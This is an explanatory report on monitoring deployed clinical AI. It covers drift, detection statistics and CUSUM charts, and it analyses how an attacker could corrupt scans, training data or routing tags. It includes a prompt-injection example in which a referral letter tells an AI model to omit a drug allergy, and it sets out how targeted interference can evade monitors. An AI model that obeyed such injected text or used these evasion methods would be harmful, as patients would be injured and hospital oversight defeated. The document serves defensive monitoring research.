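# Monitoring Clinical AI after Deployment and Testing Whole Clinical Systems against Deliberate Manipulation

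## How clinical AI works in a hospital, and how it can fail or be manipulated

Clinical AI is software, usually built with machine learning, that hospitals use to care for patients. Some programs mark suspicious areas on a scan or move urgent cases up a radiologist's queue. Others estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, write up a consultation or answer patients' questions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these programs as medical devices. It had authorised more than 1,600 of them by December 2026, according to ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical equipment and now has an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in hospitals.

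A clinical AI program that worked well when the FDA reviewed it may work less well two years later because the hospital has replaced its scanners, the mix of patients has changed, or somebody has deliberately interfered with the system. Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated measurement of an AI system's inputs, outputs, use and results after it enters clinical service. It should reveal such problems, though whether it catches deliberate interference depends a good deal on where the interference happens. It therefore helps to know the route a case takes through the hospital.

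### One chest X-ray, from scanner to report

Doctors may order a chest X-ray for a patient in intensive care after heart surgery. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* (Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the route such an image takes at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany. The scanner sends the image to the PACS, the hospital's archive for medical images. The image is in DICOM, a standard format that includes tags such as the type of scanner, the body part and the patient's identity. The archive automatically forwards the image to a commercial AI model that can detect about ten kinds of abnormality, including a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs and broken ribs. The model gives a position and a probability (high, medium or low) for each finding, and the results arrive on average about five minutes after the examination.

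A reporting program then copies the findings into a template. The radiologist opens the template next to the image, then confirms, changes or rejects each finding and adds whatever the AI missed. The finished report goes to the hospital information system and back to the PACS, where the doctors who ordered the X-ray read it.

Jorg and colleagues checked one link in this chain on 60 examinations, and all 294 of the AI's findings reached the template correctly. Reports using the pre-filled template took 67 seconds on average, compared with 86 for the older methods. But a pre-filled template may encourage automation bias, the tendency of users to accept a machine's output over their own judgement, because accepting the findings is easier than changing them. The study could not measure the size of this effect because the radiologists saw the AI's findings whichever method they used.

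A hospital with several algorithms also needs routing software to decide which image goes to which. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a router at the Mayo Clinic in the United States that applies rules to the DICOM tags to choose among 17 of the clinic's own algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reports similar rules at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam, where an image went forward only if its scanner tag had one of three values and its body-part tag read "chest" or "thorax". Images of other body parts sometimes got through because their tags were wrong, so the team added a small model before the main one to confirm that each image was a frontal chest view.

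Tags are unreliable for this purpose. Five radiology societies point out in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that the names of studies and series vary widely and change often, and that headers may be incomplete. At Mayo, a change to one series description stopped an algorithm from receiving its images. Its weekly runs fell to zero, which the team noticed from a weekly email and control charts (plots with limits that trigger an investigation when a measure crosses them).

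An assistant built on a language model, a program that generates text from text, adds further parts to the chain. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, lists tasks such a system could take on: fetching earlier scans, checking for an allergy to contrast dye, drafting the report, and telling the ward about a critical result. The assistant needs access to the patient record for these tasks. It usually also has a store of documents, such as guidelines and old letters, and a search step copies passages from them into the model's input. It also has tools, which are functions of other software that the model can call, for example to send a message or prepare an order. The record and the documents expose the model to text written by many people, and the tools allow a wrong output to take effect before a person has looked at it.

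The FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. But US law excludes administrative software and some decision support from its definition of a medical device, so an assistant of this kind can be used on a ward without FDA review.

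### How to tell whether the output is right

An AI's output is judged against ground truth, the best available answer about a case, such as a biopsy result or an expert reading. In Phu Tho, the ground truth was the radiologist's report. Nguyen and colleagues matched 6,285 examinations from two months of 2020 with their reports, and counted a report as normal only if it contained stock phrases for a normal chest wall, pleura, lung and mediastinum (the space between the lungs). By this rule, 1,756 of the examinations were abnormal.

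The AI flagged about 1,205 of those 1,756, so its sensitivity, the share of truly abnormal cases that it flags, was 68.6%. It also flagged about 730 of the 4,529 normal examinations. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that were correct, was therefore about 62% of some 1,930 flags. Radiologists see every day how often flags are correct, but sensitivity is harder for them to notice because a missed case produces no flag.

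Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common abnormality is. If only 5% of the patients had been abnormal, the same model with the same error rates would have been right in about 18% of its flags. The study's headline result, the F1 score, also depends on how common abnormality is, because it is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. Nguyen and colleagues report that it fell from 0.831 in the laboratory to 0.653 in the hospital. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set and 27.9% of the hospital's cases. If the laboratory test had about the same mix as the training set, the difference in mix alone would explain roughly half of the fall. The other half would be a real loss of accuracy, or a mismatch between the model's labels and the way Phu Tho's radiologists write.

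Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the actual rates of events. For example, when a well-calibrated model assigns a risk of 0.8, the event follows in 80% of such cases (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*). A model can lose calibration and still rank patients correctly by risk. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking stayed accurate over nine years while the predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. Doctors who treat everyone above a fixed predicted risk would then treat too many or too few patients.

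All these measures need ground truth, which hospitals often get late or for only some patients. For example, a biopsy follows a suspicious scan far more often than a clean one. The expert reading is also less reliable as ground truth in routine use, because the AI can influence it. In Phu Tho, the AI had no influence on care during the study, so the radiologists' reports were an independent check. Where the radiologist starts from a template that the AI has filled in, as in Mainz, the report partly copies the output it should be used to check.

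### Change that nobody intends

Drift is change over time that can make a model less accurate. Data drift is a change in the inputs, for instance after a hospital replaces a scanner or starts to see younger patients. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer, for instance when a new guideline redefines a disease and puts the same patient with the same test results in a different category. Prediction drift is a change in the pattern of the outputs, such as a rising share of positive findings.

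A hospital can measure prediction drift immediately, without ground truth, but the cause is ambiguous. A rise in positive findings may mean a faulty model or an outbreak. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), by an expert group that the UK's medicines regulator hosted, treats a change in how common the condition is as a separate type of drift, "target drift".

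The model itself may also change. A locked model gives the same output every time it receives the same input. The FDA, in its digital health glossary, contrasts this with a continual-learning model, which has a defined process for changing its behaviour as new data come in. Manufacturers can also update a locked model from time to time, and since 2022 US law has allowed them to get planned changes approved in advance. A model can adapt to changes in the hospital only if it is updated, but each update may make it worse at something it used to do well, and gives anyone who can influence the new training data another chance to corrupt it.

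### Change that somebody intends

Adversarial manipulation is deliberate interference meant to make an AI system give a wrong or harmful output. It can happen at several points on the route above.

An altered input is a scan, signal or record that someone has changed so that the AI misreads it. For example, an attacker might adjust the pixels of a chest X-ray so slightly that a radiologist sees no difference, but the model misses a collapsed lung it would otherwise have reported.

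Data poisoning corrupts the data used to train or update a model, so the model is already faulty before it is used on a patient. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes an insider who adds about 250 corrupted images to a training set of a million, which causes the trained model to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. This scenario and the others in the paper are hypothetical. The paper's estimate that such an attack would typically stay hidden for six to twelve months is a judgement that is not based on any recorded case.

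Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that the model treats as an instruction. A referral letter from outside the hospital might contain a sentence telling any AI assistant to leave out a drug allergy. The assistant receives the letter and its legitimate instructions as one stream of text, so it may leave the allergy out of its summary.

Someone can tamper with records or routing without changing the model or the image. If they alter the body-part tag on a chest X-ray, for example, the router may never send the X-ray to the AI. This has the same effect as the renamed series at Mayo, but for one patient instead of all of them.

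A new scanner changes every image it takes, so the resulting errors share a cause and accumulate, and a monitor that counts them will usually collect enough evidence to detect the problem eventually. An attacker, however, can choose which cases to affect. If someone had suppressed the AI's flags for five particular patients in Phu Tho during those two months, sensitivity would have dropped from 68.6% to 68.3%. The F1 score would have dropped from 0.653 to 0.651, well within the uncertainty range of 0.635 to 0.671 that Nguyen and colleagues report. Changes that small would not have given anyone monitoring those figures a reason to investigate.

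Besides choosing how many cases to affect, an attacker can pick patients for whom ground truth will come late or never, or can stop while an audit is under way. In the scenario described by Abtahi and colleagues, the errors raise no alarm because they look like a disparity in care that hospitals already know about. An informed attacker, who knows which detector is in use, can shape the interference to stay under the detector's limits. These methods don't help someone who wants to disrupt a whole department at once, because errors on that scale would be noticed much as an accident would.

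Guan and colleagues make a related distinction between drift, which changes the whole distribution of cases, and anomalies, which are single inputs that can make a model fail suddenly. They classify adversarial inputs as anomalies, but their review focuses on drift.

### Testing with an adversary in mind

Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find failures. It produces examples of how a system can fail, but little evidence of how often it will.

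In a model-level test, testers give inputs to a model and judge its outputs without the surrounding clinical system. For example, they might run altered X-rays through a copy of the Mainz chest model on a separate computer.

A system-level test covers the model together with its data sources, software, permissions, users, monitoring and fallback procedures. In Mainz, the testers would insert the altered X-ray at the scanner end, then record whether the radiologist caught the error and whether any alarm went off.

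Testing a model alone can give a different result from testing the whole clinical system. A model that fails badly alone may do no harm where a radiologist reads every image carefully. Even if altered images never fool the model, it can't protect a patient whose X-ray never reaches it.

### How little evidence exists before use

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, though their table classes four of those 34 as retrospective. Twelve devices had posted results. Only three (0.2%) had a trial that evaluated patient-centred outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology, with 1,059 devices, had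 three registered trials of any kind. Most of the 34 trials used diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit as their main endpoint, and about three-quarters enrolled fewer than 500 people.

The count may have missed some studies, because the team found trials through registry links in the FDA's public summaries, not all of which they could open, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Manufacturers may also hold unpublished results. But even if the true count were ten times higher, only about 2% of devices would have evidence on patient outcomes. The study also did not compare these devices with devices that have no AI, so it cannot show that AI devices have less evidence than other equipment.

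This is partly because most AI devices reach the US market when the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which does not require a new clinical trial. The Congressional Research Service says the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same.

For most of these devices, then, routine use is the first chance to learn how they affect patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Monitoring has to provide some of the evidence that a trial would have provided. But to notice that a system has got worse, a hospital must know how well it worked at first. Without a trial in similar patients, the hospital has to take that baseline from its own first months of use, and if the training data were poisoned, the baseline already includes the fault.

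## What statistics allows a monitor to detect

A monitor compares a clinical AI tool's current performance with its baseline and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Small differences take many cases to detect, so a small fault can go unnoticed for much longer than a large one.

The arithmetic in this section uses an invented hospital. Its tool reads 4,000 scans a month, 200 of them from patients who have the disease. The tool flags 90% of those 200, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 3,800. That makes 560 flags a month, of which 180 are correct.

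### Monitoring with ground truth

In the simplest design, the hospital measures performance on recent cases whose correct answers it knows, and raises an alarm if the result falls more than a set margin below the baseline. Guan and colleagues call this supervised monitoring.

The cases that the tool missed are hard to find. In the example, 20 patients with the disease are hidden among 3,440 unflagged scans. If radiologists reread a random 100 of those scans, they will find 0.6 missed cases on average. If a fault doubles the number of misses, they will find 1.2. With a monthly audit of that size, the hospital would take a long time to detect the increase. If it relied on later diagnoses instead, it would overestimate the tool's sensitivity, because patients with clean scans seldom have biopsies.

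To check calibration, a monitor compares predicted risks with how often the event occurs. Suppose the tool gives each of 200 patients a 20% risk. About 40 of them should have the event, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 29 and 51. If 55 have it, the tool is probably underestimating risk. But this check averages over everyone with a similar score. If an attacker lowered the scores of two very sick patients, those patients would move into a lower-risk group and add at most two events to its total.

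### Monitoring without ground truth

Hospitals can also look for changes in the inputs, the outputs or how people respond to them. These checks are fast and cheap because they don't require a correct answer for each case.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several tests for comparing old inputs with new ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of a single measurement, such as patients' ages. Maximum mean discrepancy can compare many measurements at once, such as a model's numerical summary of an image, though comparing many measurements requires more cases. Tests like these may reveal a new scanner within days, but they don't show whether the tool works well with it. They also miss concept drift and any interference after the point where the hospital measures the inputs.

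The rate of positive outputs is even easier to track, but it changes little when the tool misses more disease. If a scanner change cut the example tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the number of flags would fall from 560 to 540 a month. With the false flags and the mix of patients unchanged, a standard test would need about 29,500 scans, or more than seven months, to detect this reliably. If an attacker suppressed the flags for two diseased patients a month, the same test would need about three million scans, or 62 years.

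A third option is to monitor the model's confidence. Guan and colleagues suggest tracking how spread out its predicted probabilities are and how stable its predictions are. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a method for brain-bleed detection that compares the main model's answer with the answers of five independent submodels and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This method works on single cases, which helps against an attacker who targets few patients. However, it can't detect a mistake that all six models make, and a model can be confidently wrong.

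Finally, the hospital can record how often radiologists agree with the AI. If they read each scan before seeing the AI's answer, a disagreement gives the hospital a useful second opinion. If they start from the AI's answer, automation bias may keep agreement high while the tool gets worse. Agreement can also fall for harmless reasons, for example when a new radiologist describes small findings differently.

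Some interference can be detected without statistics. If the hospital checks that every scan it sends to the tool gets a result, it can notice a single scan that never arrived. This works only for interference that leaves a gap in the records. Detectors for altered images examine each image for signs of tampering, so their success doesn't depend on the number of patients affected.

### How long a scanner fault and an attack would last

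Now suppose the hospital has ground truth for each of the 200 diseased patients it scans every month, as soon as the scan is done. This is far better than most hospitals could manage.

The hospital wants to test whether sensitivity has fallen below its baseline. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a given size. The number of diseased patients it needs is approximately

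n = (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the baseline sensitivity and p₁ is the sensitivity after the fault. The constants come from the normal distribution, with z₁ = 1.645 giving the 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test and z₂ = 0.842 giving the 80% chance of detection.

For the scanner change, p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8:

n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)² / 0.1² ≈ 69

At 200 diseased patients a month, this takes about ten days. The tool will have missed about seven more patients than usual by then.

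The attacker suppresses detection in 1% of diseased patients, or two a month. Sensitivity falls to 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the difference in the denominator is now 0.009:

n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.312)² / 0.009² ≈ 7,050

This takes about 35 months, and the attacker will have targeted about 70 patients by then. The fall in sensitivity is one-eleventh as large as the fall after the scanner change, but the test needs about 100 times as many patients because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

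The calculation assumes that the hospital knows the baseline exactly, misses are independent of each other, the case mix stays the same, and the hospital runs the test once, after the planned number of patients. It also uses a normal approximation, which Dolin and colleagues consider reasonable when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five.

The assumption about the baseline is particularly generous. If the hospital estimated its baseline from the 1,000 diseased patients in its first five months, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, which is more than the 0.9 points the attacker takes away. Even with unlimited data afterwards, the test would have only about a 24% chance of detecting the attack. The scanner change would still be easy to detect.

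Detection is much easier if the attacker targets a particular group and the hospital suspects which one. The table shows the results when the same two patients a month all come from a smaller group and the hospital tests that group alone.

| Group's share of diseased patients | Sensitivity in the group during the attack | Diseased patients needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.1% | 7,050 | 35 months |
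| 25% | 86.4% | 472 | 9.4 months |
| 10% | 81% | 84 | 4.2 months |
| 5% | 72% | 27 | 2.7 months |

(The normal approximation is poor for the smallest group, so its figure comes from exact binomial probabilities.)

Concentrating audits matters even more when experts have little time. If they could confirm only ten diseased patients a month, random audits would take about 59 years to detect the attack, while audits of the right 5% group would take 2.7 months. But if the hospital suspected the wrong group, its audits would show a normal 90% no matter how long they continued.

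### Control charts that add up small deviations

A hospital that monitors a tool continuously has to repeat this test. If it repeated the 69-patient test all year, it would complete about 35 tests and get nearly two false alarms from a tool that had not changed.

A CUSUM chart is designed for continuous use. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, describe how it works for deaths after surgery, but the same method can count an AI's misses. After each patient, the hospital updates a running total:

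Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ), with X₀ = 0

Xₜ is the total after patient t, and Wₜ is that patient's score. The alarm goes off when Xₜ reaches a control limit, h. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period of good results doesn't build up credit that would delay an alarm later.

The score depends on how much more likely the patient's result would be if performance had deteriorated. Let c₀ be the normal miss rate, c₁ the higher miss rate that the hospital wants to detect, and yₜ = 1 if the tool missed patient t and 0 if it did not. Then

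Wₜ = ln(c₁/c₀) if yₜ = 1

Wₜ = ln((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀)) if yₜ = 0

To detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%, the hospital would add 0.69 for each miss and subtract 0.12 for each correct flag.

These scores assume that every patient is equally difficult to treat, which is rarely true. In the data that Steiner and colleagues used, from 6,994 heart operations at a British centre, the death rate was 2.5% for operations by trainee surgeons and 6.6% overall. The trainees operated on easier cases, and if an operation went badly, a consultant took over and the case counted as the consultant's. An unadjusted chart therefore made the trainees look much better than their colleagues.

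The case-mix-adjusted chart keeps the same running total but changes the scores:

Wₜ = ln((1 − pₜ + R₀pₜ)R₁ / ((1 − pₜ + R₁pₜ)R₀)) if yₜ = 1

Wₜ = ln((1 − pₜ + R₀pₜ) / (1 − pₜ + R₁pₜ)) if yₜ = 0

In surgery, yₜ = 1 means that patient t died, and pₜ is the patient's risk of death estimated before the operation. For an AI tool, yₜ = 1 would mean a miss, and pₜ would be the probability of a miss given, for example, the size of the tumour and the type of scanner. R₀ and R₁ are the factors that multiply the odds of failure, pₜ/(1 − pₜ), under normal and deteriorated performance respectively. R₀ is usually 1, and R₁ = 2 sets the chart to detect a doubling of the odds.

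With R₁ = 2, the death of one of the lowest-risk heart patients added 0.67 to the total, while the death of a much sicker patient added only 0.26. This weighting is sensible, but it lets anyone who influences pₜ influence the chart too. Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon could overstate patients' risks, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. Someone who could edit the records used to calculate an AI tool's pₜ could likewise make the tool's misses look expected.

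Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real faults. Statisticians describe a chart by its average run length, the average number of patients before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a real deterioration. Steiner and colleagues chose a limit of 4.5 for the heart centre, which gave an average of about 9,600 patients, or nine years, between false alarms. In the example hospital, raising h by 1 would make false alarms about 2.7 times rarer, but it would delay the alarm after the scanner change by about 23 diseased patients, or three and a half days. These charts work so well for large, lasting faults because a short extra delay makes false alarms much rarer.

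The trade-off between false alarms and detection delay is much worse for small faults. The running total on a chart tuned to a 20% miss rate tends to rise only when the actual miss rate exceeds 14.5%. The attacker raises the miss rate to only 10.9%, so the total keeps falling back to zero and an alarm requires a chance run of misses. The hospital could tune the chart to a smaller fault, but the chart would then detect large faults more slowly. The table gives approximate average delays for two charts, each with a false alarm every nine years on average.

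| Fault the chart is tuned to | Delay after the scanner change | Delay after the attack begins |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 80% | 20 days | 39 months |
| Sensitivity of 89.1% | 6 weeks | 19 months |

Tuning the chart to the attack halves the time needed to detect it but doubles the time needed to detect the faulty scanner. It also assumes the hospital can guess the size of the attack in advance. The chart's 19 months is shorter than the single test's 35, but the chart has a higher risk of a false alarm, roughly one in four over 35 months compared with one in twenty for the test.

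There is still a good case for using these charts. In *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner point out that pooling surgical results over time can delay detection, and their simulations favour the case-mix-adjusted CUSUM over another common chart that also updates after every patient. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues report that CUSUM detected an abrupt change in a breast-imaging dataset within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. Prathapan has also presented an FDA tool that calculates a chart's settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the detection delay.

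But the change in the breast-imaging study was 1.5 standard deviations of the performance measure. For a rate near 90% based on 40 cases a day, that would be about 7 percentage points, and the attacker's 0.9 points would be about a fifth of one standard deviation.

### The case for tests with stated error rates

Dolin and colleagues think most hospitals are far from this standard. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe existing checks as manual, sporadic and reactive. In their position paper, they argue that each monitoring question should become a formal hypothesis test, with known chances of raising a false alarm and of detecting a given fault.

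Their procedure starts with tests for a change in the data. If one of these finds a change, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen, and then looks for the patients most affected. The performance test takes the form

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the tool's performance before deployment, and M₁ is its performance now. H₀ is the hypothesis that there is no important deterioration, H₁ is the alternative, and τ is the largest drop in performance the hospital will tolerate. Another version tests only whether current performance is below a fixed minimum.

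Ground truth is the expensive part, so the paper recommends using expert time where it is most informative, such as for labeling the cases about which the model is least certain. Hospitals could also use surrogate outcomes that are available sooner, such as 30-day instead of 90-day readmission, although these may be inaccurate or may themselves drift. Another test checks for changes in how errors are distributed, so it could detect a problem in one group of patients even if average accuracy stayed the same.

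This would be a real improvement for accidental faults. It lets a hospital say what size of deterioration it could have detected, and by when, which a dashboard without error rates does not. Dolin and colleagues also compare it with three alternatives:

- Continual learning updates the model as data arrive, but needs frequent labels and makes the model harder to audit.
- Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change happened, but depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify.
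- Conformal methods monitor how unusual new cases are compared with old ones, but assume that the order of the cases carries no information. Dolin and colleagues call this assumption fragile in healthcare.

The last criticism also applies to their own proposal. They assume that cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, a stronger assumption than the one they criticise. If one technician's mistake affects thirty scans in an afternoon, those scans are not independent evidence, and the stated error rates will be wrong.

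The tolerance, τ, is a bigger problem for detecting deliberate manipulation. Hospitals need some tolerance to avoid investigating trivial changes, but if τ is 2 percentage points, the 0.9-point fall the attacker causes is within it. Collecting more data won't help, because the test is designed to detect only falls of more than 2 points.

The order of the tests could also let an attack go undetected. Dolin and colleagues list falsified patient records as a possible cause of a change in the data, but two altered cases among 4,000 scans would hardly change any distribution. A hospital that tests performance only after finding such a change may therefore never test it. And if experts label only the cases the model is uncertain about, an informed attacker has a reason to make the model confidently wrong.

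### Does it help to watch more signals and more groups?

A hospital could track many signals in many groups of patients instead of relying on overall sensitivity. An attack that doesn't show up in the average might be obvious in one group.

Suppose the hospital divides its patients into 20 equal groups and follows five signals in each, for a total of 100 monitors. If it tests each monitor monthly at the 5% level, it should expect five false alarms a month, or 60 a year, from a tool that is working normally. If the monitors were independent, 99.4% of months would contain at least one false alarm. Overlap between the monitors would cluster the false alarms without reducing their average number. Staff who investigated 60 false alarms a year would have good reason to take later alarms less seriously.

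The hospital could make each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5% per round, it could test each monitor at 0.05% instead of 5%. This lengthens the wait:

| Attack | One test at 5% | 100 tests at 0.05% each |
|---|---|---|
| All in one 5% group, tested in that group | 27 diseased patients, 2.7 months | 75 diseased patients, 7.5 months |
| Spread evenly, tested across all patients | 7,050 diseased patients, 35 months | 19,300 diseased patients, 8 years |

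So the reply is partly right. If one of the 20 groups matches the attacker's target, the hospital will probably detect the attack in under eight months instead of three years, even with the stricter tests. The attacker would have targeted about 15 patients by then. Earlier detection would help against a long campaign, but it would come too late if the attacker only wanted to harm five people.

If the attacker spreads the interference across the groups, the extra monitors make it harder to detect, because the overall test must also be stricter. An attacker working from a list of names will often do this unintentionally. The hospital could define narrower groups, but each would contain fewer patients and the number of tests would grow.

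Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods are less strict when many monitors have detected real changes at once, as might happen after a hospital installs a new records system. They help much less when only one of 100 monitors has a real fault to detect. Under e-BH, one of the suggested methods, a lone alarm has to meet the same standard as if the hospital had divided its 5% by 100.

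### When acting on the output changes the outcome

Everything so far assumes that the AI doesn't affect the outcome used to judge it. This is often false for tools that predict risk, because doctors act on the predictions.

Suppose a sepsis tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop septic shock without extra treatment. The doctors treat all 100 and halve their risk, so 20 develop it. The share of flags that appear correct has fallen from 40% to 20%, although the tool is as good as before. The records would also show 20 cases if the tool had broken and flagged 100 patients with a true risk of 20%, and the doctors had ignored it.

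*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) identifies this effect, called performativity, as a major source of bias in evaluating an algorithm. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses TREWS, a sepsis tool that made high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics and reduced deaths in hospital. If doctors come to trust such a tool more, they may treat more of the patients it flags, which would change its apparent accuracy again.

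The hospital could judge the tool using only patients who received standard care, because no extra treatment altered their outcomes. But the tool rated most of these patients low-risk, and the 2024 paper shows that tracking the overall error rate in this group can seriously delay detection. Weighting these patients to represent everyone is also difficult, because the hospital must know how likely each patient was to receive extra treatment. The better the tool, the closer those probabilities are to zero or one, and the less the hospital can learn from the remaining data.

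Feng and colleagues recommend comparing patients with the same predicted risk instead. The hospital could check whether untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% still develop septic shock as often as they used to. This comparison is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It is also valid if any bias stays constant over time. If the true risk of untreated patients is always five percentage points lower than that of others with the same prediction, the difference cancels out when the hospital compares this year with last year.

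Doctors have information that the model lacks, so the first condition will often fail. The second is more plausible over short periods, but it can fail when a new protocol or a change in staff alters who gets treatment. Neither condition lets the hospital measure sensitivity, because it doesn't know which treated patients would have become ill without treatment.

Performativity also makes some attacks harder to detect than others. If an attacker suppresses a flag, the patient probably receives standard care, and any bad outcome appears in the data. If the attacker adds a false flag, the patient receives unnecessary antibiotics and stays well. This looks like a success for the tool in the ordinary records, and an analysis limited to patients who received standard care excludes the case.

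## Experiments on detecting accidental change

Researchers usually test monitors on old hospital data. They replay the cases through an AI model, sometimes after altering them, and record which alarms go off. The experiments in this section had no attacker, so nobody tried to hide the changes from the monitors.

### Looking for COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The pandemic gave researchers an unusually clear change to look for. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They used a model to detect 14 findings, and a language-processing program extracted the correct answers from the radiologists' reports.

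The team tracked the model's accuracy mainly by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with a finding than to a random patient without it. They also looked for drift without using the correct answers, by compressing each image into 512 numbers, combining these with the model's 14 outputs, and using maximum mean discrepancy to compare 500 recent cases with 500 older ones.

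AUROC barely changed when the first wave of COVID-19 began. The drift test detected the start of the wave and its end, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that a hospital can't rely on accuracy figures to detect changes in its data.

The accuracy figures may still have been right. If the model called a COVID-19 infection pneumonia and the radiologist's report did too, the model was correct, and the drift did no harm that this study could measure. But averaging can also make harm harder to see. When the team simulated a change in the patients' hospital site, the average scores across all findings moved by less than 3%, while the scores for some individual findings moved more. Those individual scores were also much noisier, so a hospital that tracked all of them would get more false alarms.

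Kore and colleagues give a better reason to track drift even when accuracy looks stable, which is that drift can make an audit unrepresentative. Suppose a tool is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital with 90% male patients audits 90 men and 10 women each month. The audit correctly shows an error rate of about 11%. If the patients become 90% female and the hospital still audits 90 men and 10 women, the audit will still show about 11%, although the real rate is now 19%.

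### How many images a drift test needs

The same team then simulated smaller changes. They took samples of 4,000 images that matched the hospitals' usual patients, replaced between 5% and 50% of each sample with images from one group of patients, and tested whether they could detect the change.

Sensitivity varied widely between patient groups. The combined test on images and outputs detected the change when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients over 65. Young patients made up only 6% of the original population, so adding a few changed their share more. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because the tests detected extra inpatients more easily than extra outpatients, who were much rarer. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern, but they warn that a drift monitor may protect some groups of patients better than others.

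The number of images mattered just as much. With 4,000 images, the test detected an increase in male patients only after the team replaced 40% of the sample with men. If half of the patients were men at first, that would make the sample 70% male. With 500 images, the test did not detect even the largest increase. In the COVID-19 experiment, the test detected the change with samples of 500, presumably because the pandemic changed the X-rays far more than a higher share of men would.

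A hospital that takes 4,000 chest X-rays a month could run the larger test monthly. A small hospital might need most of a year to collect enough images, and by then it would have used the tool on all those patients. The study covers one hospital system and one type of image, and the team did not correct its tests for multiple comparisons, so these thresholds are only a rough guide for other hospitals.

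### Which drift alarms indicate harm

Other experiments have found a closer link between drift and accuracy. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. Researchers suddenly switched the model to images from a different equipment maker, age group or hospital department. Accuracy fell in every case, and their drift test detected the changes, although the result for the change of department was borderline.

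Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on the Mississauga study, extended the work from images to patient records in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. Their model used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Their monitor compared the model's outputs between periods or groups of patients, so it could be used before the patients' outcomes were known.

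The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital performed BNP and D-dimer blood tests, which doctors use to look for heart failure and blood clots. After each change, the model became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk (its AUROC for them fell by 0.12). The monitor did not detect a shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. A change in how often doctors order a test may affect a model's outputs much more than a change that sounds important to a doctor.

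The length of the comparison period also affected whether a shift was detected. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but when they moved a 14-day window through the records, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A short window can reveal a temporary change that a longer average hides, though it contains fewer patients.

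Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested whether drift alarms indicate harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness, blurring the image or covering its centre, and gave them to two public AI models. A monitor that used the models' internal summaries of the images raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, compared with 52% for one that used the models' outputs.

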